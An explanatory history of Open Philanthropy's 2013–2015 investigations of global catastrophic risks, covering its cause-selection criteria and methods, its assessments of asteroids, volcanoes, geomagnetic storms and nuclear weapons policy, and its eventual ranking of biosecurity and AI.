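# How Open Philanthropy investigated global catastrophic risks before it put AI first, 2013 to 2015

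## What were these investigations, and how were they done?

Between 2013 and 2015, the American funder Open Philanthropy examined more than a dozen possible global catastrophes, including asteroid strikes, nuclear war, pandemics and dangers from artificial intelligence (AI), to decide which deserved its money and staff. Most of these investigations were short. A staff member called a few experts, read what they recommended and wrote a summary for the web. Open Philanthropy used the results to choose which problems to study further and, in 2015, which to put first.

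The funder has changed its name three times. It began in late 2011, according to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy* entry, as GiveWell Labs, a project inside GiveWell, which recommends evidence-backed charities serving the world's poor. GiveWell's partner in the project was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who aimed to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes. In *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2012) wrote that the two organisations would keep a common priority list and divide the work, while each kept full authority over its own resources. In August 2014 they renamed the project the Open Philanthropy Project, partly to avoid tying it to one partner and partly because the work had moved so far from GiveWell's charity recommendations. In *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell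 Labs)*, Karnofsky (2014) wrote that the new name was as yet "only a brand". The people doing the work were still on the staff of GiveWell or Good Ventures, and their updates still appeared on GiveWell's blog. The project became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and dropped the word "Project" around the end of 2019. It took its present name, Coefficient Giving, in November 2025.

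GiveWell had always compared charities, and GiveWell Labs at first planned to compare projects, but by May 2013 Labs had decided to compare causes instead. *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs* (GiveWell, 2013) defined a cause as a set of problems or opportunities where the people and organisations involved are likely to deal with one another, and where judging many of them requires knowledge of overlapping subjects. Staff had found that when they did not know a field, each new fact sharply changed their opinion of a project in it. Karnofsky gave malaria as an example in a phone discussion that August, transcribed in *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (jefftk, 2013). Once a funder knows the people and ideas in the malaria field, every further malaria project becomes easier to judge, but that knowledge is of little use for a project in open science. Karnofsky therefore thought a funder should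 choose causes carefully first and then hire people to specialise in them. Such a commitment might last years, which is why Open Philanthropy spent so much of 2013 and 2014 choosing causes.

### What counted as a global catastrophic risk

Open Philanthropy first explored two broad categories, global catastrophic risks and US policy. The term "global catastrophic risk" has no agreed meaning. Seth Baum, who ran a small research group called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told the staff in October 2013 that some people apply it to events such as the Second World War, which do great damage but don't much change humanity's long-term development. A week earlier, Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had told them that the loosest usage includes even financial crises, while stricter usages cover only threats that could kill a large portion of humanity or disrupt industrial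 civilisation.

Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) uses the term for risks "bad enough to change the very long-term trajectory of humanity" for the worse. These outcomes range in severity from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards around the world, to the end of industrial civilisation, to human extinction.

The staff gave two reasons why a philanthropist might care about such risks. First, philosophers such as Derek Parfit and Peter Singer have argued that a premature end to human history would be very bad because so many people might otherwise live, and live well, in the future. Second, whatever one thinks about future people, governments and companies may have too little incentive to deal with an uncertain, improbable harm that would fall on everybody, so a private funder may find useful work that nobody else is doing.

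Open Philanthropy compared causes using three criteria. Importance is the amount of harm a problem does or could do. Crowdedness is how much money and attention it already gets; Open Philanthropy later described causes that get little of either as "neglected". Tractability is how far extra money or work could reduce the problem. Alexander Berger, the analyst who had carried out most of the investigations, applied all three criteria to global catastrophic risks as a group in a June 2014 post, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*.

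The group did well on importance. Any global catastrophe would be devastating, but most natural ones are so unlikely that the expected number of deaths in an average year is low, perhaps in the hundreds or thousands. Berger therefore based the case for their importance on two other points. New technologies might make a catastrophe much more likely than nature does, and anyone who gives weight to future generations will count even a very small chance of ruining their prospects as a large expected harm.

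These risks also looked promising on crowdedness. Insurance companies and the governments of rich countries exist partly to protect people against bad luck, but they appeared to pay little attention to very unlikely dangers. Berger did not find this surprising, because much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people not yet born, who cannot hold today's institutions to account, and the rest is spread so widely that no group has a strong interest in demanding action. Foundations can wait longer for results than most institutions. Even so, only climate change and nuclear security received large amounts of philanthropic money. Berger knew of no other global catastrophic risk on which philanthropists spent $10 million a year or more, although governments spent heavily on some of the others.

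The case for working on these risks was weakest on tractability. People have almost no experience of global catastrophes to learn from, and they may have to get their response right the first time. A funder would also struggle to tell whether its grants had made any difference, since usually no catastrophe happens whether or not the grants work. Berger tentatively concluded that importance and low crowdedness together outweighed these problems, but he left open the possibility that closer study of particular risks would change his mind.

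The staff used the criteria to make rough judgments rather than to produce strict scores. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, a companion post of May 2014, Karnofsky wrote that they thought they could tell enormously important policy causes from reasonably important and relatively unimportant ones, but only with limited confidence. On tractability, they could identify unusually promising causes, where a window for change seemed open, and unusually hopeless ones, where a crowded field had reached a stalemate. The rest fell in between. They thought they understood crowdedness better, although a field could be full of academics and still have hardly anyone turning the research into policy. Because these judgments were so rough, Karnofsky did not try to add the three together. He looked for causes that clearly stood out on one criterion and compared well on the other two with the other causes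 that stood out on that criterion.

### From phone call to write-up

The staff got ideas for causes from their own background knowledge, from acquaintances and from conversations with experts. Coefficient Giving later wrote, in a post on scientific research, that the staff narrowed dozens of candidates to about a dozen brief "shallow" investigations, and then to several longer "medium-depth" ones. Berger wrote that the staff usually took up a risk because they suspected other philanthropists were giving it too little attention for its importance, or because someone they knew had brought them a specific idea.

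Open Philanthropy also chose causes partly for convenience, and said so openly. In a September progress report, GiveWell (2013) described much of the work as "learning how to learn". The staff were testing ways of investigating as much as they were studying the causes, and they gave priority to causes for which they had a workable plan and a suitable person. Asteroids, the first global catastrophic risk they wrote up, in March 2013, fit this approach. One reason GiveWell (2013) gave for starting with asteroids was that the risk is "extremely quantifiable", because astronomers have estimated how many large asteroids pass near the Earth and can count how many they have found. The staff turned to AI much later. When a reader asked in December 2013 why the funder was paying AI no attention, Karnofsky replied that the staff planned to look into it fairly soon, and that their priorities depended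 partly on how easily they expected to learn about a cause.

A shallow investigation took about twenty hours. In a discussion that jefftk transcribed, Karnofsky said that a staff member would find two or three people who knew the field well, ask them who worked in it and what those people were trying to do, write up notes of the calls, read whatever the experts sent, and draft the report. Some investigations took much longer. For climate change, getting a basic feel for the literature took well over twenty hours. Berger led this work at first and hoped to finish about one report a month.

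The staff relied on conversation by choice. In March 2014 Berger told Katja Grace, a research assistant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, that the project mainly gathered what other people knew and did little original research. Most of that knowledge came from speaking to experts instead of reading papers, because only the question of importance was likely to have an academic literature. Journals don't cover which foundations have lost interest in a field, for example, but a programme officer at one of those foundations can explain it in half an hour.

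Open Philanthropy published notes of nearly all its conversations with experts in those years, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), though many introductory talks with large foundations stayed off the record. A typical example is GiveWell's *A conversation with George Perkovich on June 6, 2013* (2013), which summarizes the main points that Perkovich, who directed the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made to Berger and a colleague in the funder's first conversation on the subject. The write-up on nuclear policy appeared a month later, and its list of things a philanthropist could do about nuclear war followed the areas of work that Perkovich had named. Its footnotes cited the notes, so readers could check who had made a claim and in what terms.

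All the write-ups had nearly the same form. Each opened with a summary "in a nutshell" and then covered what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it. These three questions correspond closely to importance, tractability and crowdedness. By the time of the report on biosecurity, which covers pandemics, biological weapons and risky research, the staff had changed the middle question to "What could a new philanthropist do?" and moved it to the end. Each write-up then listed questions for further investigation, and usually included a section on process that named the people consulted and explained why the staff had chosen the topic. The early reports also had a warning at the top that the staff had worked for a fixed amount of time and had not tried to answer every question as well as they could.

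In a medium-depth investigation, the staff asked the same questions of many more people. Karnofsky described about thirty conversations and several months of work, compared with two or three conversations for a shallow investigation. The staff spoke to more people in case their first few contacts held unusual opinions. They hoped to end up with a fairly representative picture of who worked on a cause, who funded it and what the main disagreements were. They had planned to hand these longer studies to outside contractors but had found no suitable ones by September 2013, so the same few employees did all the work, slowly. GiveWell (2014) reported that by March 2014 they had completed 19 shallow investigations and two medium-depth ones across all subjects, most of them on global catastrophic risks and US policy.

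The others on the August 2013 call, including Shulman, Paul Christiano (then a graduate student at Berkeley) and Nick Beckstead of the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different plan. Christiano thought that too little was known about the long-run effects of things like economic growth and poverty relief, and that these effects mattered a great deal in deciding which causes to support. Karnofsky agreed that the questions were very important but doubted that an hour spent on them would teach him much. He expected the work to produce rough calculations about the far future that he would not trust, and he could not imagine dropping a promising, uncrowded cause because of one. He said that how crowded a field was was in some ways his favourite question, because a couple of phone calls could show whether other funders were already there.

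### When an investigation stopped

In October 2013, Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Geoengineering research* that the staff generally tried to pause an investigation when significantly improving their understanding would take far more effort than they had spent so far.

The rule compares the work needed for the next real gain in understanding with the work already done, so it tends to stop an investigation at a natural step. Suppose an analyst has spent twenty hours and spoken to three people. One more call would be easy but might add little. If a noticeably better grasp of the subject would take thirty calls and several months, the analyst stops and writes up the findings. If the next step is small, the analyst continues. The staff continued for this reason with solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. They had come across it during their shallow study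 of climate change, and moving from a few conversations to a survey of the field looked fairly easy. They spoke to a broad set of experts, attended a conference and compiled a spreadsheet of every funded project they could identify. They then paused, because they judged that a few more conversations would probably add little and that further progress would require a deep understanding of the science or the politics, which could take months or even years.

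Karnofsky said a medium-depth investigation should give a funder enough information to decide whether a cause merited a full-time person. It did not have to end in a recommendation or identify a grant worth making. In this case, the staff became more confident that philanthropists had neglected the field. They also learned that a funder would probably have to build the field up, since few organisations were ready to use the money, and that experts disagreed about whether more attention would do good or harm. Karnofsky argued that a funder with this kind of information about many causes could choose among them more rationally than most funders do, even though no formula would prove the choice right.

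The staff planned to follow this stage with what they called deep dives. Ideally a specialist would work on a single cause full time, but in late 2013 they had nobody to spare and nobody ready to hire. In *Deep Investigations of New Causes*, Karnofsky (2013) proposed learning by spending instead, through consulting contracts and exploratory grants of around $100,000 each. Fifty such projects would cost $5 million, which he put at a fraction of one per cent of what Good Ventures expected to give away over its lifetime. Berger later told Grace that spending early also helps because people seldom have proposals ready. They write them when they believe someone will pay, so a funder that hasn't offered money gets a poor view of what it could support.

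The shallow investigations were brief, as their sections on process show. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity* relied mainly on conversations with four people between July and October 2013. Two worked at foundations, the Skoll Global Threats Fund and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, and two headed university centres on infectious disease and health security. GiveWell's *Nuclear security* (2013) drew on three people but named only two, Perkovich and a programme officer at the Hewlett Foundation. The overview of global catastrophic risks rested mainly on the conversations with Baum and Shulman. In all three cases the staff also read documents that people had shared with them, and described their own investigation as "rather cursory". They later looked further into biosecurity, holding more conversations by June 2014 and doing much more work on it before ranking it in 2015.

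In a March 2015 update, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had been putting investigation ahead of publication and had finished many shallow and medium-depth studies without writing them up. One of these studies covered atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical technology for building objects atom by atom. The write-up followed in June, according to Open Philanthropy's dated list of its reports.

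### From asteroids to AI

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) was the last write-up from this period. It came out in August, almost two and a half years after the one on asteroids. By then Berger had moved to US policy, and Open Philanthropy had reported in its October 2014 update that Howie Lempel was taking charge of global catastrophic risks. Beckstead was doing shallow investigations on contract and would join the staff that December. Another contractor, David Roodman, was trying to work out how much damage a severe geomagnetic storm could do.

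| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2013 | GiveWell publishes the write-up on asteroids |
| May 2013 | GiveWell adopts the cause as its unit and sets out the three questions |
| July 2013 | GiveWell publishes its first write-up on nuclear war |
| September 2013 | GiveWell counts ten published shallow investigations and one of medium depth |
| October 2013 | GiveWell publishes the medium-depth study of geoengineering and states the stopping rule |
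| February 2014 | Open Philanthropy publishes the overview of global catastrophic risks |
| March 2014 | GiveWell sets the "stretch goal" of substantial commitments |
| June 2014 | Berger names biosecurity, geoengineering and, less firmly, AI as leading contenders |
| March 2015 | Open Philanthropy ranks biosecurity first and begins looking for a "big bet" |
| August 2015 | GiveWell publishes the write-up on AI |

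In March 2014 GiveWell set a goal of making substantial commitments to causes in both of its first two categories, global catastrophic risks and US policy, by the end of the year. It had no formal definition of a substantial commitment, but expected one to involve at least one staff member spending much of their time on the cause, a plan to continue for several years, and readiness to spend $5 million to $30 million a year. At that scale it thought it could take on no more than one to three causes in each category. Before committing, the staff would have to look at nearly all the plausible candidates, narrow them to a few contenders, study those in depth and recruit people to work on them. GiveWell called this a stretch goal because it saw a substantial probability of missing it, and in October 2014 the staff warned that the decision might slip by a couple of months.

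When Open Philanthropy made its decision in March 2015, it no longer wanted to commit large sums and years of staff time to a few causes in advance. It considered that it had met the spirit of the goal about a month late. It published a longer list of priorities as a spreadsheet and began to look for outstanding people to hire or grants to make in high-priority causes. Its new aim was to be in the late stages of at least one "big bet" within six months, meaning either a grant of $5 million or more or a full-time hire. It thought it had a moderate chance of success, and planned to narrow the list if it failed.

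Some causes suited a full-time hire better than others. Biosecurity was large and complicated, and governments already spent billions of dollars on it. Open Philanthropy thought only a specialist could find the best opportunities in the field, so hiring one became its highest priority. Geoengineering, geomagnetic storms, AI and projects that might reduce several risks at once came second. For most of these, the staff preferred to follow several fields together and make a grant when they found a good one.

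## Why did asteroids and other natural hazards rank low?

After asteroids, Open Philanthropy looked at two more natural hazards, writing up volcanoes in June 2013 and geomagnetic storms, which begin on the sun, in May 2014. By June 2014 Berger had tentatively concluded that natural dangers threaten humanity less than human-made ones. He had a general argument for this view and thought the facts about each hazard agreed with it.

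### The argument from survival

The general argument is that humans have already survived natural hazards for several hundred thousand years. If these hazards had a 10% chance of causing human extinction in every 10,000 years, the probability of surviving for 300,000 years would be 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the true risk is probably lower. Humans have no such record of surviving nuclear weapons and biotechnology, which are only decades old, and some of the most dangerous technologies may not exist yet.

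A 10% chance per 10,000 years is roughly 1 in 1,000 per century. The argument therefore casts doubt even on a rate much lower than those of the causes Berger preferred, which he thought might carry a 1% or greater risk of extreme harm in the next 50 to 100 years. He reasoned similarly about antibiotic resistance, which he grouped with the natural risks. People lived without antibiotics until about 1940, so losing them would damage public health but probably wouldn't threaten civilisation.

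The survival record is evidence only about extinction, however, because it would look the same if disasters had killed a tenth of humanity several times in the distant past. Open Philanthropy also cared about lasting setbacks that people survive, and for those it needed evidence about each hazard. Berger acknowledged that the record is also limited because modern societies depend on one another and on particular infrastructure in ways that earlier ones did not, so the same hazards could now cause different kinds of harm.

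He also noted briefly that "anthropic bias" can make this kind of reasoning suspect. If intelligent species on many planets faced a high risk of extinction, most would die out, and the few survivors might wrongly conclude from their own history that they had been safe all along. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic shadow* that, for this reason, people who rely on observed frequencies will systematically underestimate the risk of any catastrophe that destroys observers. Thomas pointed out in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that nobody could find an event in the historical record that had permanently wiped out life on Earth, because nobody would have survived it.

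Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, tested how much this objection matters. They disclosed that Open Philanthropy was one of the paper's funders. They first took the record at face value. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They set t at 200,000 years and asked which rates would make that survival very surprising. A rate of 1 in 14,000 a year makes it about a million times less likely than a negligible rate does, so they treated that rate as a nearly certain upper limit. They treated 1 in 87,000, which makes survival ten times less likely, as a probable limit. Over a century, the two limits come to about 0.7% and 0.1%. Berger's rougher, illustrative estimate of 10% per 10,000 years is about 1 in 95,000 a year, close to the probable limit.

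They then supposed that humans could study their own past only after some further step, such as the arrival of language or science, and modelled the timing of that step in four ways. In the simplest model, the step happens by chance at a constant rate, and the bias is small enough that correcting for it always less than doubles the limits. Suppose the step usually takes a million years, but the risk of extinction is so high that a species usually lasts a thousand. Nearly all of the few species that still develop science will have done so unusually fast, and their histories will be about a thousand years long. Humans have a history of 200,000 years, which lucky survival under such a high risk does not easily explain.

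This reply fails if science always takes a fixed time to appear. If it must take 195,000 years, every species that develops science will have survived that long, however high the risk was, and only the last 5,000 years count as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rejected this model because it leaves no room for chance in how cultures develop. They cited signs of art and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that the pace of development varied a good deal, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have been dating fossils 100,000 years ago, and the reply depends partly on a judgment about whether they could have.

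Evidence from other species avoids the problem, because their fate long ago has little to do with whether humans exist to study it. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains about 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Both figures are well within the limits. But the limits apply only to risks that have not grown. Modern travel could spread a natural disease much further than before, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack.

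### Asteroids

Asteroids gave Open Philanthropy its best chance to check the general argument against actual numbers. Berger began with a 2010 report by the US National Research Council, which estimated that an impact with possibly global effects has a 1 in 700,000 chance of happening in any year. That is 1 in 7,000 per century. But NASA had already tracked 93% of the near-Earth asteroids large enough to do this, meaning those at least a kilometre across, and none of them was due to hit the Earth in the next few centuries. Only the other 7% could come as a surprise:

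1/700,000 per year × 100 years × 0.07 = 1/100,000 per century

The last step assumes that the missing 7% of asteroids carry 7% of the danger. They probably carry less, because the largest asteroids are the easiest to spot, as the European Space Agency (ESA) explained in *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered*. Most estimates also put the minimum size for global effects closer to 1.5 or 2 kilometres than to one. Berger therefore called the true figure "likely lower". An asteroid about 10 kilometres across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, hits Earth about once in 100 million years, and NASA believed it had found every one of that size.

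The 93% figure was the weak point because it relied on an estimate of the total. Astronomers had found 911 large asteroids, and a NASA infrared survey that sampled the sky put the total at 981. GiveWell had not vetted this estimate but thought the method was straightforward enough to trust. Comets were harder to deal with because astronomers struggle to detect them in advance. Berger cited the scientist Vaclav Smil's estimate that the chance of a catastrophic comet collision was below 0.001% over 50 years, about as low as the remaining risk from asteroids.

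The National Research Council also expressed the danger as an average of 91 deaths a year. Asteroids kill nobody in almost every year, but the average includes very unlikely impacts that would kill very large numbers of people. It had fallen as astronomers searched for asteroids. An earlier analysis put the natural hazard, before any searching, at about 1,000 deaths a year. The same analysis expected that, once astronomers had found most of the large asteroids, nearly half of the remaining deaths would come from impacts too small to be global catastrophes.

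A donor could still have funded asteroid detection. The B612 Foundation, a non-profit, was raising $450 million for a space telescope to find 90% of the asteroids at least 140 metres across, which can devastate a region. Congress had told NASA in 2005 to meet the same target by 2020. The National Research Council estimated that meeting it even by 2030 would cost $50 million a year, but the government was spending only about $20 million.

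Asteroids looked more tractable than most catastrophes because engineers had designed several ways to deflect one and a funder could measure progress by counting discoveries. But the money would mainly have gone on finding smaller asteroids, which the government had already accepted as its job. Congress was also paying attention, and the chairman of a House committee promptly announced a hearing after a meteor injured many people in Russia in February 2013. At $30 million a year, the most that Open Philanthropy later expected to spend on a cause, the telescope would have taken fifteen years to pay for.

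### Volcanoes

Large volcanic eruptions are more likely than large asteroid impacts. Their main danger is hunger, because ash buries farmland and the weather turns darker and colder. Coefficient Giving's *Large Volcanic Eruptions* (2013) estimated that eruptions of grade 7 or above, on the logarithmic scale volcanologists use, happen once every few hundred years. The last was Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, which probably caused crop failures as far away as New England. A grade 8 eruption could cover millions of square kilometres in deep ash. Older research estimated that these happen about every 30,000 years, while newer, unpublished work estimated every 10,000 to 15,000 years.

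Berger concluded that an eruption big enough to cause major crop failures happens no more than once in 10,000 years, or less than a 1% chance per century. That upper limit is a thousand times his figure for asteroids, but he guessed that eruptions were ten to a hundred times as likely as asteroid impacts of similar severity. Later work has supported the higher frequencies for eruptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cited a 2018 estimate of one eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres every 17,000 years, or about 0.6% per century. Humans have evidently survived such eruptions. The most severe of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

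Volcanoes ranked low because Berger saw little that anyone could do about them. No technology can prevent an eruption, and none seemed likely to emerge soon. Satellites can detect unrest at a volcano, but scientists cannot be sure whether it will erupt or how violently. Stephen Sparks, a volcanologist at the University of Bristol, suggested modelling the consequences of a very large eruption, searching for dangerous volcanoes and finding better ways to see the magma inside them. He thought the smaller eruptions that occur every few hundred years especially deserved attention, according to Coefficient Giving's notes of a call with him, *Stephen Sparks, Professor, University of Bristol* (2013). Eruptions of that size are the most likely to hurt people soon, but larger ones are more likely to alter humanity's long-term course.

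Open Philanthropy had weaker grounds for ranking volcanoes low than it had for the other natural hazards. Even if people cannot stop an eruption, they can prepare for the famine that follows. Sean Brocklebank, an economist the staff consulted, proposed storing food and planning how to grow crops in a world 5 to 15°C colder for several years. He also thought the largest eruptions might give years of warning, because the ground had deformed before earlier ones. Some of the research was cheap. Sparks guessed that a project to collect better records of past eruptions had cost about a million dollars. The staff knew of no major organisation working on the humanitarian side of the problem, so they rated volcanoes very well on crowdedness. Berger listed what a philanthropist could do about volcanoes among the questions to answer before Open Philanthropy committed itself.

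### Geomagnetic storms

The staff could not tell how bad the worst case was for geomagnetic storms. An eruption on the sun can throw magnetized matter at the Earth and disturb its magnetic field. The changing field drives electric currents through long power lines and into the large transformers at their ends, which may overheat. A replacement transformer takes months to build, so a storm that ruined hundreds at once could leave a continent without power for a long time. In March 1989 a storm shut down the grid in Québec, but the operators restored 83% of the power within nine hours. The "Carrington event" of 1859 was stronger, but there was very little electrical equipment to damage at the time.

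Coefficient Giving's *Geomagnetic Storms* set out the disagreement over how much damage a storm could do. John Kappenman, a consultant, believed that a storm of a kind expected every 100 to 200 years could destroy transformers around the world and cause a years-long blackout. A power industry group expected damage mainly to older transformers. The US Department of Homeland Security observed that all the more extreme estimates came from Kappenman, who was also the only expert Open Philanthropy's staff had spoken to. In late 2014 the staff asked Roodman to investigate further.

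Newspapers had repeated an estimate by the astronomer Peter Riley that a geomagnetic storm as strong as the one in 1859 had a 12% chance of striking in any decade. Roodman (2015), in *The risk of geomagnetic storms to the grid*, put the chance at 0.33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 4%. The estimates differed mainly because Riley and Roodman extrapolated differently from the storms that scientists have measured. Riley assumed a "power law", in which enormous storms are fairly common relative to large ones. Roodman found that the number of storms falls faster with increasing strength than a power law implies.

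Roodman revised this result two years later and found it much less certain than it had looked. Standard statistical methods work well on large samples, but instruments have recorded only a few very big storms. Roodman (2017), in *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic "Big One"*, tested alternatives on simulated data, raised the central estimate to 0.70% a decade and widened the interval to between 0 and 11.6%. The top of the new range almost reached Riley's figure. The range also included the odds of 6% to 7% a decade implied by *Solar storm risk to the north American electric grid* (2013), in which the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that such storms come about every 150 years.

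The correction barely changed his overall assessment, because he doubted that a repeat of the 1859 storm would be a catastrophe. By most measures that storm was less than twice as strong as recent ones, which had done little lasting harm. He found it hard to see how a doubling in strength could raise the number of ruined transformers from a handful to hundreds. But he could not rule out a catastrophe. Tree rings from 774–775 and 992–993 may point to solar flares ten times brighter than any in recent centuries, though scientists dispute this.

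The engineering evidence was mixed. In *Coming down to earth*, an August 2015 GiveWell blog post, Roodman described tests in Japan, Finland and Québec in which transformers or scale models withstood large currents. None of the tests fully reproduced a storm, and some used new equipment. But in South Africa, eight working transformers began to deteriorate straight after a storm in 2003 and failed over weeks or months. Moderate storms might therefore cause more damage over time than extreme storms cause immediately. A manufacturer's model suggested that most transformers would be safe, but the company had published almost no details of how the model worked.

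Roodman put the probability of a catastrophe at "well under 1%/decade" but thought the subject deserved more attention. Experiments could settle many of the open questions, and he believed a few million dollars of this work might prevent trillions of dollars in damage. He stressed that this was his own view and that Open Philanthropy would weigh storms against other causes. Storms had already ranked above the other natural hazards in March 2015, before he finished. The effects of storms are still uncertain. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (2024) estimated that transformer heating in a severe storm would cost the US economy about $2.1 billion a day, but described the wider social and economic effects of extreme storms as poorly quantified.

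### Does a low risk make a low priority?

A small risk can still be worth reducing if the work is cheap enough. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, a report for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, tested this for asteroids. Newberry estimated that all the searches to date had cost about $600 million. Before the searches began, there was a 1 in 5,000 chance per century that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across would hit the Earth, and such an impact might kill 1.9 billion people. Newberry assumed, as a placeholder, that advance warning would give a 1 in 20 chance of preventing those deaths. Dividing the cost by the expected number of lives saved gives about $31,600 per life.

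US government agencies commonly value a life at about $9 million, so by that standard the searches were a bargain. They compare less well with the best conventional charities, which Newberry thought could save a life for about $3,500. But a philanthropist in 2013 could only fund further searches, which would bring a smaller benefit than those astronomers had already done. Newberry put the remaining risk at 1 in 120,000 per century, close to Berger's figure, and guessed that removing it would cost $1.2 billion. The report gives a cost of $75,000 per life for this further work, but leaves out the 1 in 20 chance that a warning would help, which raises the cost twentyfold to $1.5 million.

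| Asteroid searches | Cost | Risk of impact per century | Chance that warning prevents the deaths | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, as Newberry calculated | $600 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20 | $31,600 |
| Further, as Newberry calculated | $1.2 billion | 1 in 120,000 | Left out | $75,000 |
| Further, on the same basis as the past searches | $1.2 billion | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 20 | About $1.5 million |

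The 1 in 20 chance that a warning would prevent the deaths may be too pessimistic. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and changed its orbit. If the chance were 1 in 2, further searches would cost about $150,000 per life saved. A government might pay that, but a donor who could save a life for $3,500 would not.

Newberry's results change completely if asteroids could cause extinction and future generations count. Assuming humanity might one day spread through the Solar System, each dollar spent on past searches saved about 500 million future lives. Nearly all of that number comes from the assumed size of the future, which would raise the value of preventing any other kind of extinction just as much. The estimate therefore supports work on extinction risks in general, but gives no reason to choose asteroids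 over a larger risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues similarly concluded that reducing natural risks may be worth the money, but that limited funds may do more good against human-made dangers.

Astronomers have kept searching since then, mostly with public money. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) counted 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids. Earlier, when the total was just under 39,000, NASA listed 874 that were more than a kilometre across and estimated that 50 more remained to be found. The 874 is lower than the 911 counted in 2011, presumably because astronomers have revised some of their size estimates. With about 5% of these large asteroids still undiscovered, Berger's calculation now gives roughly 1 in 130,000 per century.

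The search for smaller asteroids is far behind the 2020 deadline that Congress set. In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said that the agency had located only about 40% of the roughly 25,000 that are more than 140 metres across, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper also reported that no system is ready to deflect one. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find them, and NASA (2026) reported in October that its sunshade was ready. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* gives a launch date of September 2027, or June 2028 at the latest, and a goal of finding two-thirds of the target objects in five years. The government is now doing the job that B612 was seeking donors for in 2013, but it will finish many years after the deadline.

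## Why did nuclear war not become a priority?

Open Philanthropy could pass over asteroids because the remaining risk was tiny, but that reason did not apply to nuclear war. In June 2014 Berger wrote that biosecurity, geoengineering and AI had more potential for extreme harm than the other risks the staff had looked at, except nuclear weapons. He left nuclear weapons off his list of leading contenders because he thought the field was more crowded. Philanthropists seemed to spend tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear security.

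Before Open Philanthropy committed itself, Berger wanted to know whether the existing funding had important gaps. The staff spent part of that autumn investigating this. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy reported that they had looked further into what a philanthropist could do about nuclear weapons, but it still did not list nuclear weapons among its priorities. It ranked a risk lower if the risk was highly unlikely to disrupt civilisation on a massive scale within a century, or if the staff had found less work that was both useful and not already being done. Berger's post and the staff's later write-up both suggest that the second reason applied to nuclear war.

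### Three conversations, then twelve

The staff wrote about nuclear war twice. In the first write-up, from July 2013, GiveWell called a global nuclear war "extremely unlikely" but had no estimate of its probability. The staff had found a consultants' report that put philanthropic funding at $31 million a year between 2010 and 2012, nearly all of it from a few foundations. They knew little about how this money was spent, except that most of it paid for policy research, and they had no strong sense of the costs or benefits of any approach. They had held only three conversations for the investigation, and they overlooked the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), one of the largest organisations in the field, until Shulman pointed out the omission. NTI, a non-profit, spent $14 million in 2012 and raised most of its money outside the big foundations.

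The second write-up, GiveWell's *Nuclear weapons policy*, came out in September 2015, six months after Open Philanthropy announced its priorities. The funder still hosts the text as Coefficient Giving's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*. The staff had by then spoken to twelve people, mostly in late 2014, including grantmakers, the president of NTI and a former official at Harvard, but they still called the investigation shallow. They described nuclear war as "unlikely" rather than "extremely unlikely", and reported that some of the people they spoke to thought the total risk had grown since the Cold War.

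The staff's estimate of the funding hardly changed. Major US foundations gave about $30 million a year, and NTI had a budget of $17 million to $18 million, which the staff counted separately. But the money now came from fewer foundations. The Hewlett Foundation, which had given about $4 million a year, was leaving the field, and the Sloan Foundation, which had given about $3 million, had already left. The MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York each gave about $10 million. By the staff's figures, those two now supplied about two-thirds of the total, up from about half in 2012.

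Governments spent far more than foundations did, but mostly on other kinds of work. The US agency that looks after the country's warheads had asked for $12.6 billion, of which only $1.9 billion was for non-proliferation. Gary Samore, the Harvard expert, told the staff that the US government spent very little on developing nuclear policy or educating people about it. Foundations paid for this work, along with advocacy and "track II" diplomacy, in which analysts and former officials from rival countries meet informally. The staff therefore looked mainly at the foundations' $30 million when they judged how crowded the field was.

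The staff found two large gaps in foundation funding, which supported very little nuclear policy work outside the United States and not much advocacy inside it. Neither gap was easy for a new funder to fill. Carl Robichaud, who made nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation, told Beckstead that work abroad might bring larger returns but that he would not advise a newcomer to start there (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14, 2014*, 2014). Many of the relevant countries had no tradition of independent security research, and some resented outside meddling. Experts disagreed about the value of advocacy. Robert Einhorn of the Brookings Institution noted that the Senate had voted down a treaty banning nuclear tests even though a large majority of Americans supported it. Robichaud thought public pressure had been essential to New START, a treaty that limited US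 and Russian warheads.

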